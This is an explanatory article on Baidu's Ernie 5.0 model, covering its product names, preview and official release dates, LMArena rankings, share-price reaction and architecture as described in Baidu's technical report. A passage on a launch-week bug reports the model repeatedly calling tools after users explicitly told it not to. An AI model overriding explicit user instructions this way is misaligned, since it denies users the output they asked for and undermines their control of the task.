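# Ernie 5.0: From Preview to Official Release, and How Users and Developers Could Use It

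## What are Ernie 5.0, the Ernie app and the Qianfan platform?

Ernie 5.0 is a large AI model from the Chinese internet company Baidu. Baidu designed it to take in and produce text, images, audio and video, previewed it on 13 November 2025 and released it officially on 22 January 2026. The public chatted with it on Baidu's Ernie website or in the Ernie phone app, while programmers and companies sent it requests from their own software through Qianfan, Baidu's cloud platform. Baidu (2025) announced this division for the preview, and Zheng (2026), in *Baidu releases latest version of its Ernie chatbot*, reported the same division for the official release.

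### Baidu and the Ernie models before 5.0

Baidu, founded in 2000, is best known for its search engine. It also runs a cloud business and a fleet of driverless taxis. Its family of AI models is called Ernie in English and Wenxin (文心) in Chinese, so "Ernie 5.0" and "Wenxin 5.0" are the same model.

Ernie 4.5, the previous generation, came out in mid-March 2025 together with Ernie X1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. In April, Baidu released "Turbo" versions of both, with Ernie 4.5 Turbo priced at a fifth of Ernie 4.5 and X1 Turbo at half of X1 (Baidu, 2025). On 30 June it published ten Ernie 4.5 models for anyone to download.

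The last big step before 5.0 was X1.1, a reasoning model that Baidu built on Ernie 4.5. Baidu (2025) presented it on 9 September and reported that it was 34.8% better than X1 on factual accuracy and 12.5% better at following instructions. Both figures are Baidu's own, as is the judgement that X1.1 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.

### One family name, several products

Most of the confusion about Ernie 5.0 arises because Baidu uses the names "Ernie" and "Wenxin" for different things, including its models and its chat service. A model computes the answers. A chat service is the website or app around it, with a menu of models, a record of past conversations, and extras such as search and writing templates. Baidu's chat service offered several models, and a reporter who tried Ernie 5.0 in November had to select it from a dropdown menu on the website (VentureBeat, 2025). Someone who opened the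 site that week and started typing may well have been using an older model.

The chat app also changed its name at some point between September 2025 and mid-January 2026, from Wenxiaoyan to Wenxin, which is also the name of the model family. In September, Baidu's English names were ERNIE Bot for the website and Wenxiaoyan for the phone app. The Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通 (2025) gave the Chinese names as 文心一言 (Wenxin Yiyan) for the website and 文小言 (Wenxiaoyan) for the app. Baidu's November announcement used "ERNIE Bot" for the whole public service and did not mention the app separately. By 16 January 2026, the app was the "Wenxin App" in GMT8 Press' *The "Multi-Person Multi-Agent" group chat function in the App* (2026). The listing in Apple's App Store, Baidu's *文心*, has the same short name and covers phones, Windows and Mac computers, and the web.

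| | Autumn 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | ERNIE 5.0 (preview), 文心5.0 | Ernie 5.0, Wenxin 5.0 |
| The chat website | ERNIE Bot, 文心一言 | Ernie Bot (Wenxin Yiyan) |
| The chat app | Wenxiaoyan in September; Baidu wrote only "ERNIE Bot" in November | Wenxin App, 文心 |
| The platform for developers | Qianfan, 千帆 | Qianfan, 千帆 |

News reports often confused these. On the day of the official release, Zheng reported in China Daily on a new version of a chatbot, "Ernie Bot (Wenxin Yiyan) 5.0", and said it had 2.4 trillion parameters, which is a property of a model, not an app. Baidu is partly responsible for the confusion, because "ERNIE-Bot" and "ERNIE-Bot-4" used to be names of models that programmers could call. Both are still listed as models in LangChain's *ChatBaiduWenxin*, a documentation page for a popular programming toolkit. In an older article, "Ernie Bot" may therefore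 refer to either the service or a model.

Baidu's search engine has another product with the Ernie name, the Wenxin (or Ernie) Assistant, 文心助手. According to Huanqiu's *百度搜索宣布文心助手AIGC创作能力升级* (2025), a 15 October report on an upgrade to the assistant, people using Baidu Search could make pictures, videos, songs and podcasts with it, and did so more than ten million times a day. This figure is easy to mistake for one about the Ernie app, and it cannot be evidence about Ernie 5.0 because it dates from a month before the preview.

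Qianfan is a different sort of thing again. It is the part of Baidu's cloud business where companies and developers rent the use of models and build software on top of them. Baidu offers its own Ernie models there alongside open models from other Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM. That a model is "on Qianfan" thus tells a reader nothing about who made it. (To complicate matters a little, Baidu also publishes a set of its own models under the name Qianfan-VL.)

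### Tokens, context windows, APIs and weights

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens. Google's *Count tokens for Gemini models* explains that a token can be as short as a single letter or as long as a whole word, and that 100 tokens equal about 60 to 80 English words for Google's own models. For Chinese, Qwen Cloud's *Token counting*, from Baidu's competitor Alibaba, gives a rule of thumb of about one and a half characters per token. The exact count depends on the model, because each developer creates its own vocabulary of tokens.

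Tokens matter to users because providers bill by them. A short question can use up more than it seems to, as a worked example in Baidu's *模型token计算说明* (2025), a guide to counting tokens, makes clear. The question asks for the current weather in Shanghai and Beijing and is 13 Chinese characters long. The request also has to describe a weather-lookup tool that the model may use, and with that description included the total comes to 181 tokens. (The model in the example is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, but the same thing happens with any model that uses tools.)

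A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can consider in one request. It has to hold the question, any accompanying documents and the conversation so far. Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B PT*, a large open model from the previous generation, has a window of 131,072 tokens, usually written as 128K. By Google's rule, that would be about 80,000 to 105,000 English words, or a fairly long book.

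An API is an interface through which a program sends requests to a model. Baidu's *Quick Start* (2026) explains the steps to new Qianfan customers. The developer first creates a key, a long secret code that identifies the account. The developer's program then sends Baidu's servers the key, the name of the model and the text of the conversation. The servers run the model and send back the answer. Because the program has to specify a model in every request, developers deal with exact version names far more than app users do.

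A model is "open-weight" if its developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the model, run it privately, adapt it and keep it for good. Ernie 4.5 is open-weight. Two days before it unveiled Ernie 5.0, Baidu released another open-weight Ernie 4.5 model, ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B-Thinking, under a licence that permits commercial use.

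Ernie 5.0 itself is proprietary. Baidu keeps the weights and lets people use the model only on its own terms. VentureBeat pointed out the contrast in November, and the technology site The Stack reported in January that the official release had not changed this (*Baidu's 2.4 trillion param GPT rival goes GA, investors love it*). On 4 February 2026 Baidu published a description of the model, *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), but not the weights. In mid-2026, Baidu's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had collections for Ernie 4.5, Qianfan-VL and the image-generation family *ERNIE-Image*, but none for Ernie 5.0.

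Every question to Ernie 5.0 goes to Baidu's servers. Baidu can also change or withdraw the model, and nobody outside Baidu can keep an old copy running. With Ernie 4.5, a company could keep running the version it had tested.

### How to read a version label

The label ERNIE-5.0-Preview-1022 has four parts: the family, the generation, the stage of release, and four digits that look like a month and a day, 22 October. Two later labels fit that reading. Pandaily's *Baidu’s ERNIE 5.0 Preview Tops LMSYS Arena, Surpassing GPT-5.2* (2025), from 24 December, concerns a version with the label Preview-1203, or 3 December. ERNIE-5.0-0110 stood in a ranking of 15 January 2026 that The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0* (2026) describes, which was five days after 10 January. (Both reports are about LMArena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers.)

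The digits are therefore very probably a month and day, though Baidu does not seem to have explained them anywhere. The date could be when training finished, when engineers froze a copy for testing, or something else. The labels also leave out the year, so 0110 is newer than 1203 although the number is smaller.

Versions can differ in more than age, and you can't tell how from the digits in their names. According to VentureBeat, Preview 1022 was a variant that Baidu had tuned for text, and in November 2025 it existed alongside a general preview meant to balance text with images, sound and video. Test results from that month for "the Ernie 5.0 preview" may be for either one.

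Some other Ernie labels include the context window size or parameter counts, which Baidu left out of the Ernie 5.0 labels. In ERNIE-4.0-8K-Preview, one of the older names in LangChain's list, 8K is the size of the context window. In ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B-PT, 300B means the model has 300 billion parameters, and A47B means 47 billion are active at a time. Only some are active because the model uses a mixture-of-experts design, which passes each token through only a few of its sub-networks. PT means the files are for PyTorch, a common programming framework.

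### What "preview" and "official release" promise

Some cloud companies define these terms in writing, most clearly Alibaba Cloud in its *Model decommissioning policy*. Alibaba calls a model "stable" when it is ready for use in real products and has commercial support. A "preview" model is for trying out new abilities and collecting feedback, and Alibaba updates it more often. Customers get at least three months' notice before Alibaba switches off a stable model, and at least 14 days' notice for a preview.

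Google's approach is similar. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* defines a stable model as one that Google supports for production use from its release date, typically with a retirement date set in advance. Google Cloud's *回答生成模型版本和生命周期*, which covers one of its question-answering services, warns that the model behind the name "preview" may change without notice and advises customers who need consistent answers to choose a specific version.

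So a preview normally offers less stability and support than a finished release. The word "preview" implies very little about price. Alibaba's definitions do not mention price, and Baidu was already charging for API use of Ernie 5.0 in November 2025, while the model was still in preview.

Baidu does not appear to have defined either term. Its November announcement used the word "preview" without saying what customers could expect from one. In April 2026 the menu of Qianfan's English documentation had pages on models, prices, token counts and features, but none on a model's life cycle. Baidu had earlier offered ERNIE-4.0-8K and ERNIE-4.0-8K-Preview side by side. Judging only by the names, it seems to have long used the label for a second, less settled version.

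Alibaba's 14 days or three months therefore can't be assumed to apply to Baidu's labels. The Stack described the January release as "GA", or general availability, the software industry's term for a finished product that any customer can buy with full support. But by The Stack's own account, Baidu had announced that both companies and consumers could now use the model. That leaves open how long a given version would stay unchanged or how much warning customers would get before it was withdrawn. Baidu also kept using the word "preview" in its own products after 22 January. As late as June 2026, it was still inviting people to switch to "文心 5.0 Preview" in the App Store listing for the Ernie app.

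## How did Ernie 5.0 go from preview to official release?

Baidu opened the preview of Ernie 5.0 to the public on 13 November 2025 and announced the official release ten weeks later, on 22 January 2026. Six dated versions appeared on LMArena between early November and mid-January. The LMArena dates below come from Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

| Date | What happened | Who could use or see it |
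|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | Preview-1022 joined LMArena's text ranking | LMArena visitors, in blind comparisons |
| 12 November | Ernie 5.0 appeared in Qianfan's model list | Developers with a Qianfan account |
| 13 November | Baidu unveiled the preview at Baidu World | The public on the Ernie website, companies on Qianfan |
| 21 November | Preview-1120 joined LMArena's vision ranking | LMArena visitors |
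| 9 December | Preview-1103 joined the text ranking | LMArena visitors |
| 22 December | Preview-1203 joined the text ranking | LMArena visitors |
| 7 January 2026 | Preview-1220 joined the vision ranking | LMArena visitors |
| 14 January | ERNIE-5.0-0110 joined the text ranking | LMArena visitors |
| 22 January | Baidu announced the official release | The public in the app and on the website, companies and developers on Qianfan |
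| 4 February | Baidu published the technical report | Anyone, to read |

### LMArena and Qianfan, 7 to 12 November

Preview-1022 was the first version that outsiders could see. The news site AIgazine reported its ranking on 8 November, citing a post on X by Baidu's account for developers. Baidu said the preview would open to the public soon at ernie.baidu.com but gave no release date.

Because LMArena's comparisons are anonymous, some people had already used the model without knowing it. Preview-1022 had collected 2,132 votes by the time AIgazine wrote about it. The dates in Arena's log show when scores were posted, and testing began earlier. The score was also tagged "preliminary", which Arena does when voters first tested a model anonymously. The tag stays until enough new votes have come in after the public release. AIgazine misread it as a hint that Baidu was still improving the model.

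On 12 November, the day before the unveiling, Baidu updated the list of models on Qianfan. According to ToolNavs' *Wenxin 5.0 unveiled on the Qianfan platform*, the recommended models now included Ernie 5.0 as the "flagship", which developers could request under two model names, ERNIE-5.0-Thinking-Preview and ernie-5.0-thinking-latest. Neither name includes a date, so developers couldn't tell from the name whether they were using Preview-1022 or another version. A name ending in "latest" usually means that the provider will switch it to newer models as they are released. ToolNavs concluded that Baidu was opening access to Ernie 5.0 in phases, because Baidu's Ernie blog still said that Preview-1022 was being tested on LMArena and that the official release would come "in the near future".

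### The unveiling at Baidu World, 13 November

In its press release for the 2025 edition of Baidu World, its main yearly event, Baidu called Ernie 5.0 "natively omni-modal", meaning that the model was built from the start to handle text, images, audio and video together. It said the model was especially good at understanding several media at once, following instructions, creative writing, factual reasoning, planning as an agent, and using tools. The press release has no test scores, parameter count or date for a full release.

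Baidu presented Ernie 5.0 on the same day as driverless taxis, digital presenters for shopping livestreams, a no-code app builder and an agent named GenFlow 3.0, among other products. Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, said the industry was moving towards a structure in which applications create 100 times the value of the models underneath them. He also called the speed of technological iteration "the only competitive moat". Baidu released a series of new versions over the next two months, which broadly fits that view.

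VentureBeat reported that Baidu showed slides in which the preview matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-5-High and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on several kinds of task, but did not publish the full scores. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 only hours earlier, so the OpenAI model in the comparison was already out of date.

The press release does not distinguish the general preview from the text-tuned Preview 1022, which had been on LMArena for six days. VentureBeat did distinguish them, and linked Preview 1022 to early access for developers. This suggests that people who selected Ernie 5.0 on the public website got the general preview, though neither Baidu nor VentureBeat said so explicitly. If so, most people who tried Ernie 5.0 that week used a different model from the one that had earned the LMArena ranking.

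### The tool-calling bug

A fault came to light soon after the launch. A developer who evaluates AI models, and who posts on X as Lisan al Gaib, asked Ernie 5.0 to produce SVG images. SVG is a picture format written as text, so a language model can make a drawing simply by writing it out. Ernie 5.0 kept calling tools instead, even after explicit instructions not to. (A tool call is a request, written by the model, for some other piece of software to do a job such as a web search and return the result.)

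The tester wrote that the benchmarks had "looked insane" before this, and suggested that either the model was "RL braindamaged" or Baidu had a serious problem with its chat platform or system prompt.

These are different faults. RL is reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A model that earned many of its rewards using tools may keep using them when nobody wants it to. This habit would be in the model's weights, so developers on Qianfan would have encountered it too. A system prompt is preset text that a chat service sends to the model with each user's message. A mistake there would affect only the chat service, and Baidu could correct it without retraining the model.

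Baidu, whose press release had listed tool use as one of the model's six strengths, replied within hours through its developer account, @ErnieforDevs. It called the behaviour "a known bug" that certain syntax could consistently trigger, said it was working on a fix, and advised users to rephrase their prompts in the meantime. Baidu did not say which syntax triggered the bug, so users had to find a safe wording by trial and error. It also did not say whether the cause was in the model or the chat service. If the bug was already known, Baidu had either opened the preview despite it or discovered it that same day.

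Baidu does not appear to have announced a fix. It may well have corrected the fault in one of the newer versions without saying so, but a developer who needed the model not to use its tools would have had to test each version to find out.

### More previews, 21 November to 7 January

Arena added five more versions of Ernie 5.0 after the unveiling, but not in the order of their labels, which are a poor guide to when the public first saw each version. Preview-1120 entered the vision ranking, which is for questions about images, one day after the date in its name. Preview-1103 has an earlier date but didn't enter the text ranking until 9 December, 36 days after that date. Preview-1203 and Preview-1220 appeared 19 and 18 days after theirs.

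The log also lists each version in only one ranking. Preview-1022, 1103, 1203 and the later 0110 were in the text ranking, while 1120 and 1220 were in the vision ranking. Baidu may have been developing a text-tuned line alongside a broader one, as VentureBeat's account of November implies, or it may have just submitted whatever was ready.

A version of Ernie 5.0 could appear on LMArena without being available in Baidu's app or on Qianfan. When Pandaily covered Preview-1203 on 24 December, it reported the version's ranking but not where people could use it. Pandaily also described Ernie 5.0 as "released in November". That description is common, but Baidu opened only a preview in November, and the official release was still a month away in late December.

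### Three dates in January: 10, 14 or 15, and 22

The "0110" in the label ERNIE-5.0-0110 probably stands for 10 January 2026. Arena added this version to its text ranking on 14 January. News reports cite the ranking of 15 January, but the one-day difference may just be due to time zones. Baidu announced the official release on 22 January.

The release and the LMArena ranking are easy to confuse because reporters put them side by side. The Decoder wrote that Ernie 5.0 was "now officially available" and went straight on to the ranking of 15 January without dating the launch, so anyone reading quickly would take 15 January for the release date. It also wrote that the model was available only at ernie.baidu.com, whereas reports from 22 January said it was in the phone app and on Qianfan too. The Stack correctly dated the announcement to the Thursday, but mentioned the ranking in the next paragraph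 as if it were part of the same news.

ERNIE-5.0-0110 was the first of the six versions without "Preview" in its name, so Baidu had dropped the word at least eight days before the launch. It is most likely the version that Baidu released on 22 January, and The Decoder treated the two as the same. China Daily and The Stack called the model only Ernie or Wenxin 5.0 in their launch reports.

### The launch on 22 January

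Baidu announced the official version at its Wenxin Moment conference. The conference's name comes from UBS's *百度發布文心大模型5.0股價造好* (2026), a market note for investors in Hong Kong. The event was held in Shanghai, according to MEXC's *Baidu (BIDU) Stock Soars as AI Model Claims Victory Over Google* (2026), an article the cryptocurrency exchange reposted from the site CoinCentral.

Wu Tian presented the model. She is a vice-president of Baidu and deputy director of China's national engineering research centre for deep learning, as Zheng reported. Wu gave more technical detail than Baidu's November press release, including that the model uses less than 3% of its 2.4 trillion parameters at a time.

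Baidu also said that 835 experts had helped to develop the model. They came from industries such as finance, healthcare and energy, and from academic subjects from mathematics to philosophy. They supplied knowledge, judged the quality of answers and checked them against professional standards. Zheng does not report how much time they spent or how their judgements were used in training, so the number is hard to interpret.

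Baidu demonstrated Ernie 5.0's creative writing with an "asset restructuring plan" in the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century Chinese novel about the decline of a wealthy family. The plan was for Grand View Garden, the family's garden in the novel. The idea is funny, and the style is fairly hard to imitate. But Baidu chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the model writes that well.

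Zheng's article ends with praise from unnamed "industry figures", who saw the launch as a sign that the omni-modal approach had matured. China Daily republished the article almost unchanged on a page for the World Internet Conference, so the two versions count as one source.

According to MEXC, Baidu claimed that Ernie 5.0 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the same two rivals as on the November slides. Both had successors by then, and Arena had been ranking Gemini 3 Pro since 18 November and GPT-5.2 since 11 December.

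As for access, the Chinese technology site DoNews, in its running list of Baidu news, reported on the day that the official version was open in the Wenxin app, on the Yiyan website and on Qianfan. The website and Qianfan had offered the preview since November. The app was the one new name, and it's unclear whether app users had been able to choose the preview. (DoNews was already writing "文心App" on 20 November 2025, so the app had probably taken its new name by then.)

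### The share price

Baidu's shares rose in Hong Kong on the day of the launch, probably by between 4% and 5%. An MEXC article first gives the rise as "nearly 10%" and later as "over 4%", to HK$160.10. A 4% gain to HK$160.10 means the shares had closed at about HK$154 the day before, so even the highest price MEXC reports, HK$160.90, was a rise of only 4.5%. The larger figure may cover more than one day. Parameter published the same numbers in almost the same words, so it adds no confirmation.

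It is unclear how much of the rise was due to Ernie 5.0, because at least part of it reflected an earlier gain in Baidu's American shares. Those shares rose 8.2% on the Nasdaq in the previous session, which ended before trading began in Hong Kong on 22 January. UBS noted that the Hong Kong shares opened higher that morning and then climbed further.

A rough calculation suggests that it was the larger part. Yang and Zhao (2026), two analysts at the broker SPDB International, gave the American share price as $162.28 in a report dated 23 January. This was probably the New York close before the launch, because MEXC's figures imply almost the same price. Each American share represents eight Hong Kong shares, so at about HK$7.8 to the dollar, $162.28 comes to HK$158 per Hong Kong share, only about 1% below the HK$160.10 that MEXC reported.

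Investors had other reasons to buy that month. The Motley Fool's *Why Baidu Is Soaring Today* (2026) reported that on 2 January the shares had jumped 13.1% by midday in New York, to their highest price since mid-2023, after Baidu filed to list its chip unit Kunlunxin on the Hong Kong stock exchange. On 20 January Baidu announced that its AI assistant had reached 200 million monthly users, and its driverless taxis had just started commercial service in Abu Dhabi. Yang and Zhao, who recommended the shares, did not include the new model among the four attractions in their summary, which were growing AI revenue, possible separate listings for the chip and taxi businesses, large cash reserves, and a possible primary listing in Hong Kong.

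The Stack nevertheless credited the announcement with lifting the shares to a four-year high (MEXC called it a three-year high) and adding about $1.67 billion to Baidu's value. The launch may have helped, since the Hang Seng index, which tracks the wider Hong Kong market, fell 0.2% that day. But given the timing, The Stack's headline, "investors love it", overstates Ernie 5.0's role.

### The technical report, 4 February

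The Decoder had complained that Baidu was offering the model without a technical report or detailed documentation. Wang and colleagues submitted a technical report on 4 February, 13 days after the launch. Companies that adopted the official version in January had to judge it by Baidu's announcements, the LMArena rankings and their own tests.

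## How does Ernie 5.0 work, and what does its design mean for running it?

Ernie 5.0 turns text, images, video and sound into one sequence of tokens and continues that sequence step by step, much as an ordinary language model continues text. It uses less than 3% of its parameters for any one token, so an answer takes fairly little computation for a model of its size, but Baidu's machines still have to hold all the parameters in memory. Nearly everything known about the design comes from the technical report Wang and colleagues at Baidu published in February 2026, and outsiders can't check most of it without the weights.

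### Turning text, pictures and sound into tokens

The model's main network, or "backbone", works only on sequences of tokens, so each medium needs its own converter. For text, Baidu trained a new tokeniser meant to handle many languages efficiently. Baidu filtered out long Chinese phrases that standard software could split into words, because they would have filled the tokeniser's vocabulary with rare entries.

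Baidu treats an image as a video with a single frame, so one tokeniser serves both. The tokeniser represents a picture at several scales, from very coarse to fine, and turns each small area into a string of bits. A string of n bits allows 2ⁿ codes, so each extra bit doubles the size of the vocabulary. Baidu began training with few bits and gradually added more, which made the early stages more stable.

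These codes are good enough for generating images, but the compression loses detail needed to understand them. For image understanding, Ernie 5.0 therefore uses uncompressed features from two image networks, one better at local detail and the other at overall meaning. A small module merges these features, reducing four neighbouring patches of an image to one token. For video, it merges 16 patches across four frames, so four frames use no more tokens than one still image of the same size. Wang and colleagues report that the merged features worked better than either network's alone, especially on documents and charts, but they give no figures for this comparison.

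The audio tokeniser divides sound into 12.5 steps per second and describes each step with several codes. The first code mostly carries the words and their meaning, and Baidu trained it to match the output of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. The other codes add progressively finer detail, such as the timbre of a voice. For audio input, Ernie 5.0 sums the codes for each step, so each step takes up only one token in the sequence. An hour of sound would take up 45,000 tokens, about a third of the 128K tokens Baidu trained the model to handle.

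Every token also has a position with three numbers, for time, height and width. In text and audio, all three are equal and increase along the sequence. In a picture, they give the frame and the place within it, so one sequence can hold both a sentence and a two-dimensional image.

### Predicting the next group of tokens

Baidu trained the backbone on a single task, "Next-Group-of-Tokens Prediction". What counts as a group depends on the medium.

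| Medium | What the model predicts at each step | Baidu's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The next token | Next-Token Prediction |
| Images | All the tokens of the next, finer scale | Next-Frame-and-Scale Prediction |
| Video | The same, one frame after another | Next-Frame-and-Scale Prediction |
| Audio | The next code for the current moment of sound | Next-Codec Prediction |

Suppose a user asks for a picture of a teapot on a table. The backbone first predicts a very coarse grid of tokens, which determines roughly where the teapot and table go. It then predicts a series of finer grids, each based on the previous one. It predicts all the tokens in a grid in parallel, which is much faster than predicting them one at a time. For a video, it completes each frame this way before starting the next, taking earlier frames into account.

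Speech works similarly. The backbone first predicts the code for meaning and feeds it back into its calculation, then predicts the finer codes one by one. This happens in the top layers of the network, within a single step of the sequence, so the extra codes don't lengthen the sequence. An audio decoder then turns the codes into sound.

A small mistake early in a long video can cause errors in everything after it. To make the model more robust to such mistakes, Baidu flipped random bits in the earlier tokens during training and had the model predict the correct tokens anyway.

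The backbone produces only low-resolution images and video because higher resolutions need longer sequences, which make training less stable. Baidu trained a second model, separately from the backbone, to add the fine detail. This is a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and gradually removing it.

### How this differs from attaching a generator to a language model

Developers usually build a model that both reads and draws by attaching a separate image or speech generator to a finished language model, an approach called late fusion. They can then improve each part on its own. Wang and colleagues argue that the generator's different training objective limits how fully it can use what the language model has understood. They also describe an "ability seesaw", in which improving performance in one medium worsens it in another. At the January launch, Baidu's Wu Tian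 told China Daily (2026) that most of the industry used late fusion, while Ernie 5.0 trained on all four media within one framework.

The argument is plausible, but Baidu has not published results from training the same model both ways, which would test it. The report's benchmark tables compare Ernie 5.0 with other companies' models, which differ in size, data and much else.

The separate diffusion model also makes the contrast less sharp than Wu's description suggests. The backbone determines what is in a picture and where, which is more than a language model does when it passes a written description to an image generator, but an attached generator still produces the finished high-resolution picture. Baidu's phrase "from scratch" likewise applies more to the backbone than to the whole system, since the audio tokeniser learned from Whisper and the image tokeniser from existing vision models.

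### Mixture of experts, with one pool for all media

In the backbone, a small component called the router scores all the experts for each token and picks the few with the highest scores. It repeats this at the next layer of experts.

In Ernie 4.5, Baidu routed different media separately. Ernie 5.0 uses one pool of experts for all media, and its router assigns tokens to experts based only on their numerical representations, without a label for whether a token comes from a sentence or a photograph. Baidu therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how many experts each medium should get.

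Wang and colleagues counted how often each expert was active and found that the experts specialised anyway, with some used for all media and others mostly for one. When they compared the most active quarter of experts for each task, text shared more of them with audio than with images or video, and image and video understanding used many of the same experts.

Image understanding and image generation had relatively few heavily used experts in common. This finding doesn't support Baidu's argument that each ability improves the other, but it doesn't refute it either, because the two tasks share the rest of the backbone.

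### 2.4 trillion parameters, fewer than 72 billion per token

Wang and colleagues describe a "trillion-parameter" model that activates less than 3% of its parameters, but they never give the total. The figure of 2.4 trillion comes from Baidu's announcements. China Daily attributed it to the company, and The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.0 tops all Chinese AI models in LMArena* also includes it. There is no independent count. Comparing the model's size with that of American rivals is also hard because, as The Stack pointed out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not disclosed the size of their recent closed models.

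Ernie 5.0 has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses less than 3% of them, or fewer than 72 billion, for each token. The large Ernie 4.5 model uses 47 billion of its 300 billion parameters, or about 16%. Ernie 5.0 is therefore eight times as big but uses at most about one and a half times as many parameters per token.

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each active parameter. That comes to fewer than 144 billion operations per token for Ernie 5.0, compared with 4.8 trillion if it used all its parameters.

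Using only some of the experts for each token does not reduce the memory needed. The router chooses experts as each token arrives, and the next token may need different ones. With thousands of people using the service at once, nearly all the experts are likely to be in use at any moment. Loading them from disk on demand would be far too slow, so all the weights have to stay in the chips' memory.

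At one byte each, Ernie 5.0's 2.4 trillion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes, which would fill 30 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each and leave no room for users' conversations. At two bytes each, they would fill 60. Baidu used a one-byte format, FP8, for much of the training and for generating answers during reinforcement learning, so it may well use FP8 in the public service too, but it hasn't said. A conventional model with 72 billion parameters would need about as much computation per token as Ernie 5.0 but, at one byte per parameter, would just fit on one such chip.

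Ernie 5.0 is therefore expensive to keep running but fairly cheap to use once it is running. Baidu has to pay for the chips however many people use the model, so the cost per answer falls as usage grows. The chips also have to exchange data constantly, because a token and the experts it needs may be on different machines. Wang and colleagues report that this traffic and the demand for memory were the two main difficulties the design caused in training.

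Uneven use of the experts can raise the cost of running the model, since some chips may be overloaded while others sit idle. Wang and colleagues found that the router balanced text tokens well among the experts in almost all layers, but relied more heavily on certain experts for image generation and audio. A service that suddenly had to generate many more images might therefore run less efficiently than one that mostly answered questions in text.

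Even if Baidu published the weights, a company would need several large servers to run Ernie 5.0 privately. That makes a smaller version attractive, and Baidu had smaller versions in mind when it trained the model.

### Elastic training

Developers usually make a smaller version by training a separate model or by compressing a finished one, and they have to repeat the work for every size. Baidu's alternative, elastic training, practises with smaller versions while training the large one. Most of the time it trains the full network, but in some steps it leaves parts out, in three ways:

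- It skips some layers in 25% of cases, which prepares the model for versions that need less memory and less computation.
- It restricts the router to a random subset of the experts in 20% of cases, for versions that need less memory.
- It sends each token to fewer experts than usual in 20% of cases, for faster answers. This saves no memory, because all the experts have to remain available.

(The report is inconsistent about the layers. Its description of the method has the 25% given here, but a later passage on the experiments puts it at 20%.)

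Baidu first tested each kind of elasticity separately on a small model with 3.2 billion parameters (454 million active), trained on 250 billion tokens. The table shows the validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts data it hasn't seen, so lower is better.

| What varied | Full model, ordinary training | Full model, elastic training | Reduced model, elastic training |
|---|---|---|---|
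| Layers | 1.945 | 1.941 | 2.137 with 12 of 16 |
| Total experts | 1.957 | 1.964 | 2.218 with 32 of 64 |
| Experts per token | 1.945 | 1.969 | 1.971 with 4 of 8; 2.003 with 2; 2.175 with 1 |

Elastic training did little harm to the full model. Wang and colleagues credit layer skipping with a slight improvement, from 1.945 to 1.941, but that is too small to mean much, because the ordinary models in the first two rows differ by 0.012, three times as much, even though they seem to have had the same design.

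Reducing the number of experts per token from eight to four barely hurt performance. Removing a quarter of the layers or half of the experts hurt it noticeably, so a version that saves memory this way probably needs further training to perform well.

### The tests on a large model

The results that Baidu emphasises come from a much larger model, ERNIE 5.0-Exp. Wang and colleagues present them in the report's introduction as findings about Ernie 5.0, but their detailed account shows that they used this experimental model. They don't give its size or explain how it relates to the public versions. It differs from the model in their main benchmark tables, since it scored 73.35 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, while "ERNIE 5.0" scored 76.21.

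In one test, cutting the number of experts per token to a quarter, without retraining, made the model generate text more than 15% faster. Its average score on seven benchmarks fell from 75.55 to 74.43. Coding fell the most, by 2.65 points.

Using a quarter of the experts yields a gain of only 15% because the model still has to do all its other work, such as relating each token to the earlier ones and moving data between chips. If the work that was cut fell by exactly three quarters, a 15% gain would mean that it had previously taken up only about 17% of the time. The change therefore gives a service under heavy load a modest saving but slightly lowers quality.

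In the other test, Baidu reduced the number of layers, the total number of experts and the number of experts per token together. The resulting model had 35.8% of the original's total parameters and 53.7% of its active ones, and it averaged 75.17, only 0.38 points below the full model. If the same proportions applied, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters would shrink to about 860 billion, with fewer than 39 billion active. At one byte per parameter, the smaller model would fit on 11 of the 80-gigabyte chips instead of 30.

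That is an impressive result, but the small model needed further training. Baidu extracted it from an earlier stage of the large model, then put it through the later stages of training with the same data and methods as the full model. Elastic training saved Baidu a second run of pre-training, the longest and usually most expensive stage. Wang and colleagues don't compare the result with a model of the same size trained separately from the start, so it is unclear whether elastic training produces better small models or just cheaper ones. Either way, it gave Baidu a practical way to make later models, including Ernie 5.1, which was derived from Ernie 5.0.

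### Post-training

Pre-training produces a model that can continue a sequence, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Baidu first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from good examples of requests and answers, including long chains of reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning on tasks such as reasoning, following instructions and acting as an agent, and automatic verifiers scored the model's answers. Generating the answers took more than 90% of this stage's time, and a few very long ones could delay a whole batch. Baidu had the idle chips start on later batches but kept the questions in their original order, because training on whichever answers finished first would have favoured easy questions. It also gave less weight to questions the model had already mastered. For very hard questions, it supplied the beginning of a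 worked solution and revealed less of it as training went on. Wang and colleagues show training curves for only one of their techniques, a filter for cases where the training and answering software disagreed too much, so it is hard to tell how much the others helped.

### What Baidu left out

The report is generous with some engineering details, such as learning rates and how Baidu divided the work among chips. It leaves out much that a customer or a rival would want to know:

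- the total number of parameters, layers and experts, and how many experts each token uses
- the datasets, their proportions and the date at which they end (Baidu mentions web pages, books, scientific publications and code, and gives the amount only as "trillions" of text tokens and multimodal items)
- the type and number of chips used for training, how long it took and what it cost
- the size of the separate diffusion model, and whether the 2.4 trillion includes it
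- what the 835 outside experts contributed to training
- the hardware and number format behind the public service

The paper also has no section on safety testing. Its tables include one test of harmful requests, AdvBench, but only as part of a benchmark for voice assistants.

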